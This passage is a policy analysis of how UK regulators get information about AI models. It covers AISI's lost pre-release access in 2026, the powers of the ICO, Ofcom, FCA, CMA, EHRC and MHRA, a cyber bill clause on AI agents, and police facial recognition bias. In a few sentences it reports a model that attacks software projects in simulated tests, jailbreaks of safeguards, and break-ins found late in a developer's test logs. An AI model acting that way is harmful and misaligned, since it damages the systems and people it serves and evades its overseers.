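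A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said this was normal for new frontier models "because they're American companies". The policy does not seem to have applied to every model, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. American officials may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

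The evidence about which models AISI missed is uneven.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |

The entry for Opus 5.5 is based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers but not AISI, though it does not present the list as complete. Kelly also reported that AISI would not get OpenAI's new models, but neither company had confirmed this to him. OpenAI added an appendix about Sol and Luna to Astra's system card on the day it released them, so the public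 did receive the developer's own information.

The reports mention no legal order behind Washington's request, but both companies had good reason to take it seriously. In June the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and O'Brien reports that Anthropic took them offline to comply. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. President Trump had also signed an order that month creating a voluntary system for US officials to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

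The request was for the United States to test first, and it did not rule out British tests later. But the order can determine whether AISI has any time to test before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned release. If both governments start at once, each has up to 30 days. If AISI has to wait and American officials take all 30 days, AISI can't start until release day unless the developer delays the launch for it, which a developer racing its competitors is unlikely to do.

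### How access returned

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. AISI would again be able to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. AISI was affected for longer, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes developers as free under the new US position to share their models with AISI without running afoul of the administration. This removes an obstacle to testing, but developers can still refuse to share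 their models.

It is difficult to measure what Britain lost in those weeks. AISI could have studied Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 once they went on sale, as any customer could, but only with their safeguards on and after British businesses had begun to use them. It could not have done even that with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to approved organisations. No public evidence suggests that AISI would have found a serious flaw in any of the models it missed, though testing them was the way to find out.

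The episode weakens Narayan's July argument that Britain's "state capacity" had secured access, because AISI's staff were just as capable in September. Access stopped because of a decision in Washington and returned after a minister lobbied there. AISI's expertise may have helped Narayan make his case, but it did not prevent the original request.

It does not follow that a British law would have kept the models coming. The answer depends on what the American government had done:

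- If it had only asked, a legal duty in Britain might have helped. Anthropic could have replied that it had to give AISI the model before selling it in the UK.
- If it had banned the export of the model, as it did in June, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. It could have kept the model out of Britain, in which case AISI would still have had nothing to test.

In the second case, a law would at least have stopped British customers from using a model that AISI had not seen. But they would also have gone without the model, a risk that Reynolds, the business secretary, has cited in arguing against legislation.

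### Do the findings reach regulators?

AISI shares what it learns with the security agencies, but its route for sharing findings with the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the MHRA is much less clear. AISI talks to Ofcom often, which may be useful, but no Act of Parliament established AISI, so no founding law sets out what it must pass on, to whom or how quickly. By contrast, an Act usually defines what a regulator may do with the information it collects.

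Confidentiality is one likely obstacle to AISI sharing its findings with regulators. A developer that gives AISI an unreleased model and a list of its weak points is trusting it with commercial secrets, and might be more cautious if AISI sent everything to regulators that can fine the developer. AISI could pass on a warning without the technical details, or share a result only after the developer had fixed the problem, but it is unclear whether its agreements with developers allow this. It is also unclear whether any regulator has opened an investigation, issued guidance or changed a rule because of an unpublished AISI finding.

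Regulators can read what AISI publishes, but they may have to wait for it and may then need more information to use it. Suppose a British bank had begun using GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to maintain its software. The FCA would want to know that Astra sometimes attacks software projects in simulations. If it relied on AISI's publications, it would have learned this on 28 September. It would then need to know how often the attacks succeed with OpenAI's classifiers on, since that is how the bank would be using the model. AISI tested with the classifiers off, so its figure of 29.2% does not measure this. OpenAI is better placed to provide the information because it runs the classifiers and monitors how customers use the model.

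The published findings are less useful to other regulators. Ofcom might learn something from AISI's work on safeguards, although a jailbreak that works on biological questions may not work on requests for illegal images. An MHRA official assessing a diagnostic device needs to know how often it misses a disease, which a simulated attack on a computer network cannot show.

Financial authorities have reacted quickly to news about a model's abilities. Jones recalls that an earlier Claude Mythos model prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that criminals or hostile states could use it against the financial system. AISI is strongest on cyber risk, so an arrangement to send its results to the Bank of England and the FCA before a release would be the easiest to justify. For bias or clinical accuracy, AISI would first have to start running the tests, or regulators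 would have to get the evidence from the companies.

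## What information can UK regulators already demand?

Several UK regulators can legally require a company to hand over documents or answer questions, and some can use these powers on the developer of a general-purpose model. But none of them can demand a model's safety tests just because the model is about to be released. Each power is for a particular job, such as protecting personal data or supervising banks, and the regulator can ask only for what that job requires.

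Baroness Lloyd, a minister, repeated in February 2026 that existing rules apply to AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament. But those rules differ widely in whom a regulator can question and how early.

### The ICO can ask about training

The ICO's main tool is the information notice, a formal demand for information. Under the Data Protection Act 2018 it can send one to any controller (an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data) or processor (one that handles the data on a controller's behalf). If it suspects a breach, it can send a notice to anyone who may have relevant information. In urgent cases it can demand an answer within 24 hours. An assessment notice lets ICO staff enter premises, inspect documents and watch how a system handles data. A company that ignores either notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

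The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added to these powers. The ICO can now:

- demand specific documents as well as information
- require a company to commission and pay for a report by an approved expert
- require current and former staff to attend an interview, if it suspects a breach.

The power to require a report may be the most useful for regulating AI because it can produce new evidence when a developer has none to hand over, for example because it never tested its model for bias.

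The ICO can also act earlier than most regulators. Developers train large models on text and images from the web, which contain personal data, so data protection law can apply months before release. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plan to train models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. The company went ahead that September after changing how users could object. Before starting any high-risk use of personal data, an organisation must assess the risks and consult the ICO if it cannot reduce them enough. Otherwise, the ICO sees the assessment only if it asks for it.

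Data protection law covers some companies with no office in Britain, including those that offer services to people here or monitor their behaviour. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal confirmed that the law could apply to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. A Californian developer that sells a chatbot to the British public is therefore likely to fall under the ICO's jurisdiction.

The ICO has investigated both deployers and developers. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot that Snap had built on OpenAI's technology. The ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, including children, before the launch. Snap then carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024, about a year after My AI became available to British users. In February 2026 the ICO opened investigations into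 X and the developer xAI over xAI's chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people.

The ICO's powers to demand information depend on personal data being involved. It could ask a developer whether its model treats loan applicants fairly, since fairness is a principle of data protection law, but it would struggle to justify a notice asking whether the same model can help someone make a nerve agent.

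### Ofcom can order a demonstration

Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its work under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, but Ofcom can also demand information from anyone else who appears to have it. If a social network builds another company's model into its service, Ofcom could demand information from that company too.

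Ofcom can also require a service to run a test or demonstration of its systems while officials watch remotely. The test must concern online safety, and Ofcom has to ask for each one. Ofcom can also appoint an outside expert (a "skilled person") to report on a service, and the service's suppliers must help that expert.

The Act requires a service to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its design. A social network would normally have to do this before adding an image generator. Ofcom can demand the assessment, but only a few of the largest services have to send a copy without being asked.

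Ofcom explained in November 2024 which AI services the Online Safety Act covers. A chatbot is covered if it searches several websites or lets users share what it produces with other users, and a service that generates pornography must check users' ages. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time may be outside the Act. As a result, when Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the Grok images in January 2026, it could investigate the social network where people were posting them but had much less power over the separate Grok app. The following month the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

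Ofcom can send notices abroad but may find it hard to get answers. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to an information request. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI developer has more to lose in Britain than 4chan, including paying customers, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But the threat would be weaker against a small foreign company that gives its model away.

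### The FCA and PRA mostly have to go through the bank

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can require the firms they supervise to provide information and documents. These firms also have a general duty to volunteer important information. The power to require information extends to companies connected with a firm, such as others in the same group, but a developer does not become connected with a bank by selling it a model.

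Suppose the FCA wants to know whether an American model has made a British lender's decisions unfair. The lender must provide its contract, its own trials and its records of decisions. It cannot provide the developer's unpublished tests unless it has them. The regulators have three other ways to reach the developer:

- They can order a skilled-person review of the lender. Anyone who supplies the lender with services relevant to the review must give the expert reasonable help, and a court can enforce this.
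- The PRA can ask a supplier directly for information that bears on the stability of the financial system.
- The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence.

The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England directly oversee critical third parties, wherever they are based. The regulators' rules, in force since January 2025, require these companies to report serious incidents and to test whether they can keep their services running through severe disruption. A developer could fall under this regime if enough banks came to depend on its model. But the tests would cover the resilience of its services to financial firms, so they might show how quickly the developer could restore a failed model without showing whether the model wrongly rejected borrowers.

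In January 2026, a year after the regime began, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies and pressed it to designate the main AI and cloud providers. Neither the FCA nor the PRA is publicly known to have used a formal power to obtain a frontier developer's safety tests.

These regulators can act before a bank starts using a model because they can ask the bank about its plans. They have more difficulty with the model's release, which usually happens earlier and involves a company they do not supervise.

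### The CMA and the EHRC need a formal inquiry

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has strong powers to demand information from companies, but it can use them only for an open case or a specific competition or consumer function, such as reviewing a merger, studying a market, investigating anti-competitive conduct or enforcing consumer law. In 2024 and 2025 it examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It looked at who controlled whom and whether the deals could harm competition, and took none of them to an in-depth investigation. The reviews gave the CMA access to developers' internal documents, but did not make it responsible for judging whether their models were safe.

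Two other powers are more directly relevant to safety. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can require a company it has designated as having "strategic market status" to carry out a specified test or demonstration. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, including the AI summaries that appear above search results but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA can also require evidence from a company it suspects of misleading consumers. If a developer advertised its chatbot as safe for children, the CMA could ask what tests supported the claim, but it would find it harder to question a developer that made no such claim.

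The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in England, Scotland and Wales. Under the Equality Act 2006, it can demand documents and oral evidence from any person during a formal inquiry, an investigation or an assessment of a public body. The EHRC must suspect that someone has broken equality law before it opens an investigation, but not before it opens an inquiry. It could therefore open an inquiry into how employers use AI to hire people and require them to hand over their bias tests.

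The 2006 Act gives the EHRC no clear way to enforce such a notice against a company based entirely abroad. The EHRC is also small, and an inquiry is a slow way to learn about a model that its developer may replace within months.

The table compares these powers.

| Regulator | When it can demand information | Can it reach a foreign developer? | Can it act before release? | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
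| ICO | When it needs it to oversee the use of personal data | Yes, if UK data protection law covers the developer | Yes, including during training | Investigations of Snap's My AI and xAI's Grok |
| Ofcom | When it needs it for its online safety work | Yes, but enforcement abroad is difficult | Sometimes, mainly before a change to a service the Act covers | Investigation of X over Grok |
| FCA and PRA | When supervising firms or protecting financial stability | Mostly through the firm, or directly if the Treasury designates the developer | Before a bank uses the model, but rarely before the model's release | None known on a frontier developer's safety tests |
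| CMA | During a competition, merger, market or consumer case | Yes, if it has enough connection with the UK | Yes, if the case covers an unreleased product | Merger reviews involving OpenAI and Anthropic |
| EHRC | During a formal inquiry, investigation or assessment | No clear route | Possible, but unlikely in practice | None known on a developer |

One regulator's information does not automatically reach the others. Financial services law, for example, makes it an offence to disclose confidential information that the FCA has obtained from a firm, unless the firm consents or a legal exception applies. Exceptions often allow regulators to share information for their official work, and the ICO, Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA cooperate through a joint forum. But the regulator holding the information still has to recognise that another regulator needs it and check that the law allows it to be shared.

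A regulator also has to know enough to ask a useful question. Even then, a developer cannot disclose incidents it has not noticed, such as the break-ins that Anthropic was slow to find in its own test logs.

### Medical software needs evidence before it goes on sale

The UK requires safety evidence before release for some AI products, mainly medical devices. Self-driving vehicles also need authorisation. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software can be a medical device in its own right, such as an app that examines a photograph of a mole for signs of cancer. The manufacturer must show that the app is safe and works as intended before selling it in Britain.

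Under the regulations, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA works out the intention from the label, instructions and advertising. A manufacturer that makes medical claims cannot avoid the rules by stating elsewhere that its product is not a medical device.

The manufacturer then has to find out which risk class its software belongs to. The lowest is Class I, followed by Classes IIa, IIb and III. In every class it must:

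- manage the risks of the device
- evaluate the clinical evidence that it works
- keep technical documents showing that it meets the rules
- register the device with the MHRA.

A manufacturer based abroad must also appoint a representative in the UK, so the MHRA has someone within reach of British law.

The amount of outside checking depends on the device's class. For Class IIa and above, an independent organisation called an approved body must review the evidence before the device goes on sale, though Britain also accepts many devices that have passed the equivalent European checks. The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I device declares for itself that the device meets the rules. Much medical software has been in Class I under the British rules, and the MHRA has planned to move some of it into higher classes. Until that happens, the manufacturer must still have evidence for such software,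 but it is possible that nobody outside the company will read that evidence before patients use the product.

The MHRA can ask to see the evidence at any time, and can issue a formal information notice under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 when deciding whether to take enforcement action. It can also restrict or stop sales. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

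General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside medical device rules. In March 2023, the MHRA said that a large language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer offers it for general purposes and doesn't claim that it can be used medically. It probably becomes one if someone adapts or promotes it for a medical purpose. Many people ask chatbots about their symptoms, but users' intentions don't determine whether a chatbot is a medical device. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, at first outside the UK, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

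Two products built on the same model can face different rules. Suppose a company sells a general assistant, and a hospital supplier adapts the model behind it to suggest diagnoses from patients' notes. The supplier needs clinical evidence for its product, but the company needs none for the assistant, even if it gives a member of the public the same answer to the same question. A wrong answer from the assistant could be more dangerous, because no doctor is there to check it.

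The supplier may also have trouble producing its evidence. It can test how often its product misses a disease, but it may not know what data the developer used to train the model or what changed in the latest update. The device rules give the supplier no right to the developer's records, so it has to get them by contract. If the developer refuses, the supplier has to test its product more thoroughly, limit what the product does or choose another model.

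### The clause on AI agents

In October 2026 the government began creating another route to information about AI, through a cyber security law. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) amends 2018 regulations that protect essential services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water from cyber-attacks and other failures. As introduced in November 2025, the bill had no clause specifically about AI.

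In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against AI cyber-attacks and loss of control. He mentioned reporting near misses, reducing the risks that AI creates across organisations and learning from AI incidents. A week later, the government tabled an amendment containing a new clause on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The House of Lords added the clause to the Bill at report stage on 26 October. The amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

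The clause leaves the practical rules to secondary legislation, which is regulations that ministers make later under an Act. The government has promised to consult industry first. Those regulations will have to settle what counts as an AI incident or near miss, who must report it and how quickly, and what a company must do to reduce the risk. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but cannot amend them.

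The Bill works by placing duties on "regulated persons", who are mostly organisations that run important services. They include:

- operators of essential services, such as power companies and hospitals
- large data centres
- providers of online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

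Shelby's guide for practitioners, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026), treats data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers as the main additions to the 2018 regime. Under the Bill's faster reporting timetable, a regulated organisation must give an initial warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours (Shelby, 2026). The powers to require information are in clause 20 of the original Bill (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Explanatory Notes*, 2025).

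The list does not include developers of AI models. Over the summer, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service in the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They wanted the minister to say whether the existing definition already included generative AI models. Some developers may be covered because of another part of their business. Google, for instance, sells cloud computing as well as building Gemini. Anthropic would not be covered unless its own service counted as cloud computing or a regulator designated it as a critical supplier.

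To designate a supplier, a regulator has to show that the company supplies a regulated organisation directly and that a failure of its systems could disrupt the service. The disruption must also be likely to affect the economy or daily life significantly. A developer whose agent helped run the electricity grid might meet this test, but one whose chatbot helped the grid operator's staff write emails probably would not.

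A regulator could also learn about a model through the organisations it regulates. The government has said regulations will set out how these organisations must manage risks from their suppliers, for example through contracts, security checks or continuity plans. A hospital could then insist on seeing a developer's test results before connecting an agent to its systems, and its regulator could ask the hospital for them. This would work better for a large health service than for a small supplier with little bargaining power.

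### Could the clause require tests before release?

Accounts of the clause differ. In an opinion piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require developers to test their models. Smith argued that a developer could count as a critical supplier under the Bill if an energy company or data centre used its model, and complained that Parliament would have little time to examine such a broad power.

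The government has described narrower plans. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published a week before the amendment, mentions reporting serious incidents and near misses, learning from them and protecting essential services, but not compulsory tests before release. In it, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but no legal penalty backed this appeal.

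These accounts can both be accurate, because Smith was describing how far ministers might go and the government was describing what it planned to do. The clause does not itself require anyone to test a model. If Smith's reading of the power is right, later regulations could require a regulated developer to test one, in some cases before release. Suppose a regulator had designated a developer because its agent helped run several power stations. Regulations might require the developer to test each new version before the power stations received it. If the developer released the new version to everyone on the same day, the test would in effect come before release.

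But the Bill is a poor basis for a general duty to test models. A regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier only because of what it supplies to a regulated organisation, so a new developer could release its first model before any regulator had a reason to designate it. The tests would also have to concern the security and resilience of the systems behind that organisation's services. They might cover an agent that could damage a water company's network, but not a model's bias against job applicants, which other laws would cover.

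The clause could still give regulators information they lack now, particularly about near misses after an agent is in use. How much will depend on whether the regulations apply to developers or only to the organisations that use their models. A power company may notice an agent behaving strangely and report it, but only the developer can search its records for other cases.

The House of Commons must also approve the clause, having finished its main debates on the Bill in June, before the amendment existed. According to UK Parliament's record, the Bill reached the Lords on 17 June and peers examined it in committee in early September. After the report stage in October, it still needed a third reading in the Lords, the Commons' agreement to the Lords' changes, and royal assent. The Prime Minister's Office was still calling it a bill when it set out Burnham's plans for AI that autumn. Royal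 assent would not immediately change anything for developers, because ministers would still have to consult on the regulations and make them.

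## What evidence does a regulator need to judge dangerous bias?

A regulator with the power to ask for evidence of bias still has to know what to ask for. A model can have high overall accuracy and still treat one group much worse than another. This bias becomes dangerous when it affects a serious decision, such as whom the police question, who gets a job interview or how much care a disabled person receives.

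### Two ways to measure bias

Bias can mean unequal outcomes or unequal error rates. To compare outcomes in recruitment, an investigator works out how often the tool selects people from each group:

- selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied
- impact ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate

A ratio of 1 means that the tool selects both groups equally often. To compare errors, the investigator also has to know which applicants were suitable for the job:

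- false positive rate = unsuitable people selected ÷ all unsuitable people
- false negative rate = suitable people rejected ÷ all suitable people

A tool can do well on error rates but badly on the impact ratio. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are suitable in group A and 30 in group B. The tool selects 80% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It selects 45 people from group A (40 suitable and 5 unsuitable) and 31 from group B (24 suitable and 7 unsuitable). The impact ratio is 31 ÷ 45, or 0.69.

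The employer could select 45 people from each group. But group B has only 30 suitable applicants, so at least 15 of its 45 would be unsuitable. The false positive rate for group B would rise from 10% to at least 21%, while group A's would stay at 10%.

This conflict arises whenever the groups differ in how many people are suitable, because:

selection rate = (share suitable × share of suitable people selected) + (share unsuitable × false positive rate)

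If a tool has the same error rates for two groups but the share of suitable people differs between them, its selection rates must also differ. The only exception is a tool that selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which is no better than choosing at random.

The choice between comparing error rates and comparing outcomes depends partly on how suitability was judged. If it was judged from managers' past ratings, and those managers unfairly marked group B down, a model with equal error rates would reproduce their prejudice. Comparing outcomes would show the gap between the groups, but some gaps have a good explanation, such as a required qualification that fewer people in one group hold. A regulator therefore needs both measures, and needs to know how the developer or employer decided who was suitable.

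### When a gap could be chance

Suppose a recruitment tool selects 30% of applicants from one group and 21% from another. The impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. Under the "four fifths rule", every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's, so many companies would treat this result as a warning. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes the rule as a common minimum threshold among suppliers of these tools. The rule comes from 1978 US guidelines, and the Equality Act 2010 has no such cut-off. A British tribunal would ask whether the tool puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it.

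The ratio alone does not show whether the gap is real.

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | Chance of a gap this large if the tool treats both groups alike | Likely range of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 21 | 0.70 | About 1 in 7 | From 3 points in the other direction to 21 points |
| 1,000 | 300 and 210 | 0.70 | About 4 in a million | 5 to 13 points |

The gap could easily be luck with 100 applicants in each group, but luck is a very unlikely explanation with 1,000. Very large samples can reveal real gaps that few people would think matter. If 100,000 people applied from each group and the tool selected 30% of one and 29.5% of the other, the gap would probably be real, but the ratio of the two selection rates would be 0.98.

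A developer that reports "no significant difference" may therefore have a fair model or may have tested too few people to find out. To tell which, a regulator needs:

- **Results for each subgroup**, including combinations such as Black women, because an average for all Black people or all women can hide a problem.
- **Sample sizes**, counted in people as well as tests, since a hundred tests on one person's photographs reveal little about anyone else.
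- **The test data**, or a good description of it, including who the people were and how the testers knew the right answers.
- **The decision threshold**, which is the score at which the system selects, rejects or flags someone.
- **The intended use**, including what happens to a person after the system makes a mistake.

The developer usually cannot supply all of this before release, because the deployer decides the last two. Suppose a model scores job applicants from 0 to 100. One employer interviews everyone who scores above 60. This selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. Another employer has more applicants and interviews only those who score above 80. This selects 10% of group A and 5% of group B, a ratio of 0.50. Only the second employer has a serious problem, although both use the same model.

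The danger from bias also depends on the task and the population. A model that scores American CVs fairly may mark down British applicants whose schools and qualifications rarely appeared in its training data. If an employer uses the model only to correct spelling, the same weakness may do no harm. A test before release can identify a risk of bias, but it cannot settle whether a particular employer's use of the model will be fair.

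### How the police algorithm performed

British police use of facial recognition software is a good example of how much the threshold matters. Police compare pictures of unknown suspects, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar two faces are and returns the closest matches, which a trained operator and an investigating officer must check. It is a specialised product, not a general-purpose model, but the government paid for unusually thorough tests of it.

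The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of version 5.5 of the software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, mostly custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of those searches. A regulator with only that evidence would have concluded that the software worked almost perfectly for everyone.

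In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was a false positive. The large differences appeared in these searches. The table shows how often the software found the right person at a strict threshold of 0.9, and how often it returned a false positive at four thresholds.

| Group | Right person found at 0.9 | False positives at 0.9 | At 0.85 | At 0.8 | At 0.7 |
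|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| White | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

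At a match threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it was less likely to find a Black person who was in the database. At 0.8 it found almost everyone, but pictures of Black and Asian people produced false positives far more often than pictures of white people. The false positive rate for Black people was 5.5% overall, but 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

The sample was too small to measure these differences precisely. It included only 60 Black women, and the laboratory's margin of error puts their false positive rate between about 5% and 15%. The rate for white women is based on very few errors. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women at certain settings. The gap is clearly large, but another sample could easily produce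 a multiple of 40 or 200.

The laboratory's volunteers also had mostly clear, well-posed photographs. CCTV pictures are often worse, which can change the scores and the best threshold.

People whose custody photographs the software wrongly returns may become suspects. How many come from each group depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this for a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong people at the top of the results. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9%, still far more than their share of about 1% of the arrests the laboratory used. White men would make up 29% in that case, although they accounted for 69% of those arrests.

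An earlier test by the same laboratory, of different software made by NEC, also showed that the threshold matters. The Metropolitan Police used the NEC software to scan crowds for wanted people. MCTD, a research centre at Cambridge, noted that differences between groups were statistically insignificant at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports a significant imbalance affecting Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. A force could therefore quote the test accurately and still run the system unfairly by lowering the threshold slightly.

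### Who knew about the police algorithm, and when

The Home Office commissioned the tests of the Cognitec software in the winter of 2023. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025) that it did so as the system's provider, so that police forces could check they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality. The police and ministers received the results long before the data protection regulator did.

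| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than for men |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the National Physical Laboratory's findings |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

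The 2022 and September 2024 entries come from Wilding and Boffey, and the ministers' dates come from Parallel Parliament's *Police*. Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said on 5 December 2025 that it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", despite the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

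The ICO missed both the test results and the police chiefs' decision to reverse a change that had greatly reduced the bias. After learning of the bias in September 2024, police chiefs ordered forces to use a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey found that the share of searches producing a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and police chiefs reversed the change the following month.

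Some of the lost matches would have been wrong, but others might have helped to solve serious crimes, and the figures do not show how many of each there were. The police and the Home Office made this trade-off without telling the ICO, the regulator responsible for fair use of personal data. The ICO could have used its legal powers to demand the results, but only if it had suspected they existed.

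The Home Office and police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. But the Home Office claims in its summary of the tests that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if they are in the database. The laboratory measured 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police were probably using a setting of about 0.8 or lower. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office said the bias occurred seems to have included the police's normal setting.

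### Would a duty on Cognitec have helped?

Requiring Cognitec to test its software before release might have helped a little. The company released version 5.5 in 2020, and the police began using an updated algorithm in 2021. If Cognitec had been required to publish false positive rates by ethnicity and sex at several thresholds, the Home Office could have seen the risk before choosing the software. The ICO would also have had a reason to ask what threshold the police planned to use.

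The Home Office had a warning from its own tests in 2022 but kept the system. Cognitec's software had reached version 5.9 by the time the results came out, while the police were still using 5.5, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Testing each new release would not have helped the people in the police database unless someone installed it. The ICO lacked information mainly because the Home Office did not share what it knew, and requiring the Home Office to report the bias would have addressed that directly.

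In 2026, a parliamentary committee wrote to ask whether police were still using the old algorithm. Its letter mentioned allegations of wrongful arrest, including one from after the laboratory's report. Police documents had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but the documents relied on forces to report such arrests.

In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the algorithm used in retrospective facial recognition searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and others did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. The Home Office had relied on human checks to stop the algorithm's bias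 from harming people. A regulator would therefore need evidence about those checks, which laboratory tests of the algorithm could not have provided, as well as about the software.

The ICO has been gathering its own evidence by auditing police forces. It audited five and made 107 recommendations, some of them about checking for accuracy and bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Essex Police, one of the forces the ICO worked with, had already paused its live facial recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports. But even the government can lack information about how the technology is used. PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* found that the Home Office was not tracking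 forces' use of it.

The government now plans to require independent bias testing of the technologies that police use. This duty would apply at the point of use, where someone can test the actual threshold and database. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers also promised a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system, but they did not explain who would receive the test results. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a technology works and is acceptable.

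The Home Office also announced that a replacement algorithm "without bias" would be available to forces from 2027. In December 2025 it had said, more carefully, that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The ICO or the new watchdog would need to know whether forces choose those settings.
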